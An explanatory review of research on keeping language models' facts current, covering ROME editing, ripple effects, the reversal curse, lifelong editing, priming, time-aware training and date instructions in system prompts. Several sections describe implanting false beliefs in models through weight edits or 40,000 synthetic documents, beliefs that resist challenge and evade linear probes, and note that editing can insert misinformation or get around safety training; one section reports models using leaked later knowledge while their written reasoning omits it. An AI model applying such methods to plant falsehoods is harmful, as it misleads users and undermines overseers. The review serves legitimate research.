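"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal, and every hidden state was recorded. The second added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. The third kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the first run, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

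Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately, was mainly responsible.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated a matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k\*, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk\* is the value, meaning what the model recalls about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME computes the subject's key and searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general idea of what the subject is. It then replaces W with

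Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying out gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the subject's key now retrieves the new value. Any other key k retrieves its old value plus Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is close to zero if k has little in common with k\*.

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. An edit changes only one matrix and needs no training documents. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) still lists this kind of editing among the most common approaches, and notes that the same methods can put misinformation into a model or get around its safety training.

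Going by the formula, ROME may have two problems with Norland's exit from the Harbour Pact. It stores the change under a key for "Norland", so a question that starts from the Harbour Pact uses a different key and may still retrieve the old list of members. ROME also needs a new answer to replace the old one. When a governor is replaced, the new governor's name is that answer, but a state that leaves an alliance may not join another, so the developer would have to write in something like "no alliance".

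### Testing the ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the first broad test of what else changes after an edit. They used 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata and 2,000 older facts that they had falsified, half of them about popular subjects. They tested the edits with six kinds of questions, averaging about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge beforehand.

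| Kind of question | Example for Norland | ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Is Estmark still an ally of Norland? | 27% |
| Fact about the new answer | If Norland joins another pact, where is that pact's headquarters? | 38% |
| Fact that leads to the subject | Which pact includes the country whose capital is Norhaven? | 38% |
| Other name for the subject | Which pact does the Republic of Norland belong to? | at least 87% |
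| Other answers to the same question | Which other alliances does Norland have? | no average given |
| Unrelated fact about the subject | What is Norland's capital? | 38% |

The last row is the most worrying, because those answers should not have changed. Two other editing methods did about as badly. Average accuracy across all the models was between 38% and 66%.

Cohen and colleagues read samples of ROME's failures and found the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, the edited model gave a new wrong answer, unrelated text or something like "unknown". When an edit fails, the model would thus be less likely to repeat that Estmark is Norland's ally than to fail in one of these other ways.

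Facts about popular subjects were harder to update. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more facts connected to it. Facts about a well-known alliance would be similarly hard to update.

Putting the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the model. On Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 29 points higher than the editing method ROME. The models tested are small by current standards, and editing worked better on the larger ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

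Later work has tried to explain and reduce these failures. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares how training on the edited fact would change the model's weights with how training on a related fact would change them. The more similar the changes, the more likely the edit is to carry over to the related fact. Research on the problem continued in 2026 with *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

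### A fact learned in one direction

A model that has learned "Norland has left the Harbour Pact" may not be able to answer "Which country has left the Harbour Pact?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, the trained models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

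*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states the problem for relations in general. If A has relation R to B, then B has the inverse relation R⁻¹ to A, and a model trained only on the first statement may fail on the second. The inverse of "is a member of" is "has as a member", while "is an ally of" is its own inverse. But swapping the names isn't always valid. For example, Norland can have a naval base in Estmark without Estmark having one in Norland.

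The reversal curse comes at least partly from how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds that a model learns to recall a name only if it has to predict that name during training. Even models that can recall a fact in both directions seem to store each direction separately.

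Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that models trained on "A is B" still fail to infer "B is A" after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare even in a collection that large. Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. Researchers were still proposing new remedies in 2026, so the problem evidently persists with ordinary next-word training.

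The order in which a text states a fact probably matters little for a famous alliance, since people write both "Norland left the pact" and "the pact lost Norland". It matters more for obscure bodies and for manually written updates, though whoever writes an update can avoid the problem by stating the fact both ways.

### Half a million updates

To make a model current, a developer has to change many facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) turned changes made to Wikidata from February to July 2024 into 506,035 questions with answers. They fed these in eight batches to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

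ROME and a successor called MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. An earlier paper, *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), reports that MEMIT can make up to 10,000 edits at once, but here the edits were made one after another. A third method, designed for long series of edits, lost its benefit within 10,000 edits.

Ordinary *fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model further on a limited set of examples, did better. To save computing power, Thede and colleagues trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates. Accuracy then fell to its starting level or below, because the model forgot older facts as it learned new ones. Blending the add-on matrices from successive batches slowed learning at first but kept the model stable to the end.

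Looking up the stored questions and answers when the model was used worked better than every method that changed the weights, but took up to twice as long to run. It hardly helped with questions that required two facts, such as which alliance the country whose capital is Norhaven belongs to, because the system found both facts only about 10% of the time.

Many of the half million updates concerned obscure facts. A developer who cared only about governments, alliances and the heads of large organizations would probably need fewer than 100,000 updates. Fine-tuning worked in that range, but the number would still exceed the few hundred that ROME could handle.

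### New facts in the wrong places

Training a model on a new fact can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on one short text at a time, mixed in with ordinary training material. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

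Training a model on a new text can make the text's key word more probable in unrelated sentences on the same theme. This effect is called *priming*, and it is measured by how many times more probable the word becomes. In 1,320 experiments, the best predictor of priming was how improbable the model had found the key word in the new text before training. Priming occurred mostly when that probability was below about one in a thousand. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce this pattern. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it caused much less priming.

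The changes a model most needs to learn are the ones it assigns low probability, and training on them may introduce errors into its other answers. For example, if a text reports that Norland has signed a defence treaty with a distant rival of the pact, a model trained on it might start naming that rival in answers about other countries' alliances.

The researchers found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. The first is to rewrite the text so that it builds up to the surprising word in smaller steps, which cut priming by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models. For Norland, the text might first describe a quarrel over bases, then a vote in parliament, then the formal notice of withdrawal. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%. The researchers found this method by accident,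 and nobody knows quite why it works.

### Forty thousand documents about one fact

Training data describes a real event from many angles, in news stories, speeches and textbooks. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* imitates this variety with generated documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false statements, then tested how deeply the model believed them.

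Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the statement was true. A second language model then came up with kinds of document that might exist in that world, and wrote and revised examples of them. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model, not counting the training. Belief in the statement usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

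They compared this with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a method derived from ROME, on 24 statements. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model used the new fact without being asked about it, they had the model write software for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The equivalent for Norland would be to ask the model to plan the pact's next exercise or estimate its combined forces.

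AlphaEdit did poorly throughout and often added one part of a story without the rest, as Cohen and colleagues' results would suggest. The system prompt changed the model's answers, but the model stopped asserting the claim when challenged. Models trained on the documents used the new fact in related tasks and usually kept asserting it, even when told that their training had included something false or when a second model argued against it for four turns.

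A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, instead of on varied documents, did just as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect consequences. So a developer who trained a model on thousands of versions of Norland's press release would probably get one that could recite the departure but work out few of its consequences.

### Why plausible facts are easier to implant

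Slocum and colleagues sorted their false statements by how believable they were before training. Models learned to believe plausible claims about recent events, such as a false account of why Estonia's coalition fell in 2022, but not flagrant falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but rejected it when asked to find the error in a text. The probability that a model gave to a false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief.

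This looks encouraging for updates, because nothing in the old training data contradicts an event after the cutoff. Implanted statements about such events also resembled true ones inside the model. A linear probe trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths failed to detect any of these statements.

However, these were easy cases. The researchers had chosen surprising real events and implanted a less surprising false version of each, for example that the uprising against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had failed in December 2024. The untrained model already leaned toward many of these false versions. Updating a model about Norland would instead replace an expected state of affairs with a surprising one. A departure from an alliance is still much closer to the Estonian example than to a new law of gravity, so the method would probably work, though it might need more documents.

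The same experiments show that the quality of the evidence matters little in training. Removing all credible people and institutions from the documents made almost no difference. Adding a notice at the top of each document saying that its content was false also made almost no difference, except for the flagrant falsehoods. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would give a document labelled false hardly any weight. A developer therefore has to check each fact before training a model on it.

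Intensive training on one subject also makes a model bring it up too often. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the new fact when answering distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to predict. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which also embeds new facts in stories, lists similar risks, including inconsistent answers when two updates conflict.

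### Continuing the original training

*Continued pretraining* resumes a model's original next-word training, using newer text. Nobody has to list the facts that have changed, and real coverage of an event already has the variety that synthetic documents imitate. Stories about Norland's departure would mention the remaining members, the base closures and the cancelled exercise, stating these facts in both directions and in many wordings.

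Loureiro and colleagues updated their Twitter language models every three months, and the latest version predicted old and new posts about equally well. This suggests that a model can be updated without forgetting much. But the test measured how well the models predicted words, and a model can get better at predicting the news without correctly inferring what follows from it.

Further training needs far more text and computing power than an edit, and it gives the developer less control. It can reinforce the fact it should replace, because new collections of web pages contain many old ones, as Cheng and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues also observed priming when they inserted their texts during continued pretraining on Wikipedia. A model may also fail to learn of an event that gets little coverage. If a model needs thousands of documents to take in a new fact, as Slocum and colleagues'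 did, a change of leadership in a small regional body will often have too few. That comparison is rough, because their documents had to overcome existing beliefs and ordinary news often does not.

### Does an updated model judge the next report differently?

None of these studies measures whether updating one relation changes how a model judges further reports that depend on it. They test whether the model states the new fact, draws conclusions from it and defends it. Those abilities should help, but changing one of a model's answers doesn't always change related ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for instance, could edit the year a model stated without changing the year its verbs implied.

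The closest evidence is a side experiment in which Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate how artificial 40 of the training documents looked. The original Llama rated most of them as highly artificial. Models trained on a subject rated its documents as more realistic than the original did, and for two of the more plausible subjects, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Trained models also usually failed to find the false claim in a text that agreed with what they had learned.

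So changing a belief can change how a model judges a text. But these texts repeated the implanted fact, and the models had already seen the documents they rated. The results therefore don't show whether changing a model's beliefs about Norland would make it find a new report, such as one of shots fired at the border with Estmark, more credible.

In the earlier example of expelled troops, a model that was certain the alliance still held gave the news agency's story a probability of 17%. An update that made the model fully accept the end of the alliance would raise this to 98%, but one that only taught it to recite that the alliance was over would leave the estimate near 17%.

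Researchers could test this with existing methods by implanting the departure and then having the model rate reports it had never seen. These would describe a clash and a joint exercise between Norland and Estmark, and the same events between two states that are still allies. The model should rate the clash between Norland and Estmark as more credible than before and their exercise as less credible, while its ratings for the other pair should not change. Without the second pair, a model that had started rating all border clashes as more credible could be mistaken for one that had learned about Norland.

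Such a test should also include search results. When Slocum and colleagues gave a trained model a detailed web page that contradicted the implanted fact, its belief in that fact fell sharply. An untrained model accepted a page supporting the falsehood about as readily. So a model that had learned of Norland's departure could stop believing it for the rest of a conversation if a search returned an old page listing six members.

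## Training models to take account of time

An old web page that lists Norland among the Harbour Pact's six members is accurate for the year it was written. A model that read the page as a statement about that year would have no reason to give up its newer belief. But ordinary training mostly ignores the dates of documents, so models get little practice at reading this way. *Time-aware training* attaches dates to texts or questions so that the model can connect facts with periods.

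Suppose a model learned from text written in 2024 that two states are allies, and it now reads a report from 2026 that one has expelled the other's troops. Three abilities would help it:

- tying the fact to a date, so that the alliance counts as something true in 2024
- expecting unseen change, so that the model allows some chance that the alliance has ended since then
- judging the report, by combining that chance with the quality of the evidence

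Most of the research so far concerns the first ability.

### A year in front of every sentence

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tried about the simplest method there is. They took sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018, blanked out a name or a date in each, and trained Google's T5 model to fill the gap. In front of each sentence they put its year of publication. One example, slightly shortened, looked like this:

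> year: 2017 The pound faces pressure … but the ___ election could hit euro

The missing word is "French". Without the year, "German" or "Italian" would fit about as well. An ordinary model of this kind learns P(y|x), the probability of the missing words y given the surrounding text x. This model also takes the year t as input, so it learns P(y|x, t).

To test the result, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in questions drawn from Wikidata. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The questions cover nine relations, including positions held, party membership, heads of government and ownership, but not alliances or hostilities.

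A model trained on the same sentences without the years often gave whichever answer was most prominent over the whole period. For 2014, it gave Theresa May's position as prime minister, while the model trained with the years correctly gave Home Secretary. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Training | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
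|---|---|---|
| One model, no years | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with years | 29.6 | 22.2 |

According to Dhingra and colleagues, the dated model did better on 2019–20, after the news training had ended, because it carried unchanged facts forward more reliably. No model predicted the facts that changed. Carrying facts forward is usually right over a year or two, but it is also what ChatGPT did when it insisted that Maduro was still in power.

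The models showed some sign of the second ability. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018, moved the year forward step by step to 2029, and tracked the probability of the old answer. That probability fell for every model. In the dated model, it fell faster for facts that had had several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one, as if the model had learned from the news roughly how likely a fact was to change over time.

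Another check used 86 handwritten questions about places. The host city of basketball's All-Star Game changes often, for example, while the Space Needle stays in Seattle. The dated model was most uncertain about answers that change often, and its uncertainty about the others stayed roughly level until 2022. For questions set in later years, it became less certain even about landmarks. A version of T5 without the news training was equally confident about every answer, however far in the future the question was set.

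These tests show that the model ranked facts sensibly by how uncertain they were, but not that its probabilities fell by the right amount, because the researchers did not compare the drop with how often such facts really change. The year of publication is also a crude label for the period an article describes, since an article from 2017 may be about 1945.

### Answering as of a chosen year

A model can give an outdated fact even when its training data included the newer one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 20,148 undated questions, each of which had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers best matched those for 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022.

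The researchers then tried two ways to get the model to answer as of 2022. The first was a prompt that mentioned the year and included five worked examples. The second was fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. On a similar overlap score, the largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 before either change, 27.4 with the prompt and 27.9 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning seems to have brought out facts the model already had. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the researchers had picked training questions that the model had some chance of answering correctly before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on answers from randomly chosen years instead, the model's answers did not shift toward the recent past.

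So developers can correct some outdated answers without new data, as long as the change happened before the model's training cutoff. For later changes the method might even do harm, because it trains the model to treat the cutoff as the present whenever a question is undated.

In a variant that looks safer, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to name a year before answering. For each training question, they used the latest year whose answer the model could produce. This version scored slightly lower for 2022 (25.7), but it did best when an answer from any year counted. A reply of this kind would have served Wired better, by saying that Maduro was president according to information from 2024.

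### Periods as directions in the weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, looked for time in the weights themselves. They fine-tuned copies of T5 on text from single years or months and subtracted the original weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_t for the weights after training on period t, the *time vector* is

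τ_t = θ_t − θ₀.

Vectors for neighbouring periods were similar, and averaging two of them gave a usable model for the years in between. On news from 2013 to 2015, a model tuned to 2012 had a perplexity of 13.92 and one tuned to 2016 had 13.84. Adding the average of the two vectors to the original weights gave 13.77, compared with 13.65 for models tuned to the right year. The gain was larger for classifying texts by political affiliation, where averaging recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by tuning to the wrong year. The vectors also captured seasonal patterns, since a model tuned to one month of news did relatively well on the same month in other years.

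Nylund and colleagues also report improvements on "future" years. They started from a model that summarizes news from 2012 and added the difference between a vector for later news and a vector for 2012 news. The resulting model summarized the later year's news better, without training on any example summaries from that year. The method still needs ordinary text from the later year, so the year is "future" only in the sense that no example summaries from it are used. They also tried many weightings of the vectors and reported the best one for each year, which makes the method look better than it would if the weighting had to be chosen in advance.

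*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) extends the idea to search software. The method adjusts the part of a system that decides which documents match a question, and it is aimed at periods for which the software has no training data. A search tool tuned to the right period could help a model find the current page, but the model could still reject what the page says.

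### Keeping up month by month

Developers who update a model continually must decide how much old text to keep in the training mixture. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated this by training models on 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. Training on each new month alone made the models forget earlier ones. A better method took half of each month's training text from the new crawl and half from older crawls, and made smaller changes to the weights as time went on. On web pages held back for testing, it roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 62% less computation.

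Replaying old text during training makes models worse at subjects that change quickly. It helped the models with mathematics and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, but hurt them with PyTorch, a library from 2016, because so much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. Replay could also make models' beliefs about governments less accurate, since replayed pages name former ministers and nothing in the training marks those pages as old.

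Adding dates to training text might let a model learn new facts without losing old ones. When Dhingra and colleagues updated a model trained on dated text, using equal parts 2019 news and older news, 10,000 training steps worked as well as 300,000 steps from scratch, and the model kept its older facts. The model trained without dates lost some of them. Li and colleagues list adding dates to documents as future work, so their study doesn't show whether the benefit carries over to general web text. They also measured their models mainly by perplexity, which shows little about whether a model would name the right minister.

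### Asking a model to forget

Researchers often want a model to answer as if it were some earlier date, for instance to see whether it could have forecast an election. This task is also a useful test of how firmly the model's knowledge is tied to time, because a model that stored each fact with its period could leave out everything after a given date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 questions were known before every model's training cutoff, and the other 276 were answered after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well.

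They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the questions they had already seen answered. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavy coverage makes knowledge of political events harder to suppress.

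The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on questions settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most or all of that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), even though GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions whose answers neither model could have seen. This is good evidence that DeepSeek benefited from leaked knowledge of the answers.

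The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning, which didn't mention later events in more than 98% of cases. Models trained specially for reasoning mentioned them even less often but had a larger unfair advantage. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch when a model stated one year but used verbs that implied another.

Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff in a sentence, recall a relevant fact with its year, and then answer. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66% on multiple-choice questions about what would follow if later events were unknown. Asking it to think step by step instead cut the rate to 25%, perhaps because longer reasoning brought up more facts from after the cutoff.

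They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with pretended knowledge cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The average success rate rose from 72% to 90%. This result is weaker than it looks because the right answer was always "No", so a model that had only become more likely to deny that events had happened would also have improved. That tendency is the fault that matters when a model reads news.

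### Training on critiques

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that a model can't learn to limit its answers to what was known at a given date by copying good answers, because the same answer can be acceptable for one date and not for another. For example, a description of Twitter as of May 2015 should mention its chief executive, Dick Costolo, and leave out Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022.

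They therefore trained models to criticize answers. Each training example consisted of a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, followed by a critique by GPT-5.4. The critique included an explanation of which claims came from after the date and ended with a verdict on whether the answer was acceptable. After training, the models answered questions without writing a critique first.

| Model | Answers that gave away the later outcome | Leaked claims in encyclopedia-style texts |
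|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 77% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to copy good answers | 36% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 1% | 14% |

The first column counts every answer that matches the real outcome as a leak, even an honest prediction that turned out to be correct. Such predictions probably explain part of GPT-5.4's rate of 50% when the cutoff was one day before the event, compared with 7% at thirty days. Because refusals don't count as leaks, a model could reach 1% by refusing to predict.

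The results for the encyclopedia texts are more convincing because accuracy rose from 62% to 66% while the leaks fell. When the researchers replaced the critiques with ones that checked only whether claims were true, the leaks went back to 22%, so the benefit came from comparing claims with dates.

The instruction "Use only information available before [date]" worked better than "Assume today is [date]", and each worked better when placed before the question than after it.

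### A model that never saw the later years

The surest way to keep a model from using facts from after a given date is to leave them out of its training. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A modern model wrote the examples for the question-and-answer stage of training. To keep later facts out, the examples were allowed to contain only words from each year's documents and connecting words such as "and".

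The models judged whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. Models with no training data from the year in question predicted the next day's returns fairly well. The 2024 model did even better on the same headlines, partly because its training data covered later events.

A model that lacks information may not recognize that it lacks it. When the researchers asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025, it invented an answer. A clean cutoff limits a model's knowledge to the years before one date, but the model must still learn that the world continued afterwards.

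### From going back to going forward

A model has to leave out later facts it learned in training when it answers as of an earlier date, while answering about a time after its training data ends requires it to stop treating old facts as current before it has learned the new ones. Results from one task therefore don't transfer directly to the other, but both require the model to link facts to the periods when they were true.

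If telling a model to ignore everything after 2022 removes only half the effect of later knowledge, then telling it that today is December 2026 probably won't fully stop it from relying on what was true in 2024. The poor result for politics suggests that outdated beliefs about governments and alliances may be especially hard to correct this way.

Training a model to reason about a later date is easier in one respect than training it to reason about an earlier one. The report supplies the new fact, so the model only has to lower its confidence in the old one, not suppress it. Training on critiques might carry over well to this case. A developer could give a model a stored belief, the date of its information, today's date and a report, and train it to explain how much the belief should count against the report. The examples would have to include false reports as well as true ones, or the model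 might learn to accept every report.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a related skill, searching for information from the right period. It describes a legal research system trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Lawyers often need the law as it stood at a particular time, but systems without this training favored the period around their training cutoff. The reward depended on the outcome, and the model learned to include dates in its searches without being told how to phrase them. It did so in more than 500 searches, compared with 97 to 227 for the other systems, and its measured consistency with the right period improved by 58% to 80%. A similar habit might have kept GPT-5.6 Luna from searching for PayPal's previous chief executive when it needed the current one.

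| Method | Ties facts to dates | Expects unseen change | Judges a report of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in front of training texts | Trained and measured | Partly measured, as falling confidence | Not measured |
| Tuning to a chosen year | Trained and measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Time vectors | Measured on whole periods of text, not single facts | Not measured | Not measured |
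| Monthly updates | Not trained, since the texts carry no dates | Not measured | Not measured |
| Separate models for each year | One cutoff for everything, confirmed by perplexity | Not measured | Not measured |
| Critiques of answers | Trained and measured for past cutoffs | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reinforcement learning for legal search | Trained and measured through searches | Not measured | Not measured |

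The last column is the one that would have mattered on the morning of the Caracas raid. For now, developers mostly address it with written instructions.

### What developers tell their models

The system prompt for Claude Opus 4, published in 2025 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, gave the current date. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, also gives the end of January 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. If a user mentions a later event, the model should say that it often "can't know either way". When it names an elected official, it should add that the information may be out of date.

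This instruction addresses much of what went wrong in the Maduro case. It gives the model both dates, which makes the time between them easy to work out, and it rules out a flat denial. But it treats an unsupported claim and a well-sourced article much alike. A model that responds to a New York Times article with "I can't know either way" is still giving the newspaper too little weight.

Anthropic used the Claude Opus 5 prompt to supply facts about one subject, the company's own models. Anthropic had suspended access to two of them in June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after Claude's training data ended. In a passage from the August prompt, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to confirm these events "accurately and matter-of-factly", not to deny the suspension, and to check for newer information when it can search. This should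 work well for a handful of events, but no developer can list every change of government in a prompt.

Google's guidance is shorter. Tabbit, a site that collects prompts, reproduces Google's templates for developers using Gemini 3 Flash. One includes an instruction to follow the current date when writing search queries, along with the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives the model's cutoff as January 2025. These lines address the model's habit of treating 2026 as the future but leave it to work out what may have changed since the cutoff.

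That last step may be where models need the most help. Ahmed and colleagues found that changing the date in a prompt hardly affected how models used outdated advice, but stating when the advice had lapsed made a large difference. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI assistants that resume a conversation weeks or months after a planned event. In one condition the assistant has to look up the date with a clock tool, in another the prompt includes the date, and in a third the prompt also states whether the event has passed. *TIME* (2026) treats the passing of time in a conversation as a cue that earlier assumptions may no longer hold. An equivalent prompt for beliefs about the world would state how many months had passed and which kinds of relation often end in that time.

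Such instructions also reach only some users. Anthropic notes that its published prompts do not apply to programs other companies build on Claude, so those companies have to supply the date and any advice about recent events themselves. As of November 2026, the prompt published for each current model is one Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic has not published the prompts for chats with search, so outsiders cannot check how Claude is instructed to treat a search result that contradicts its training.
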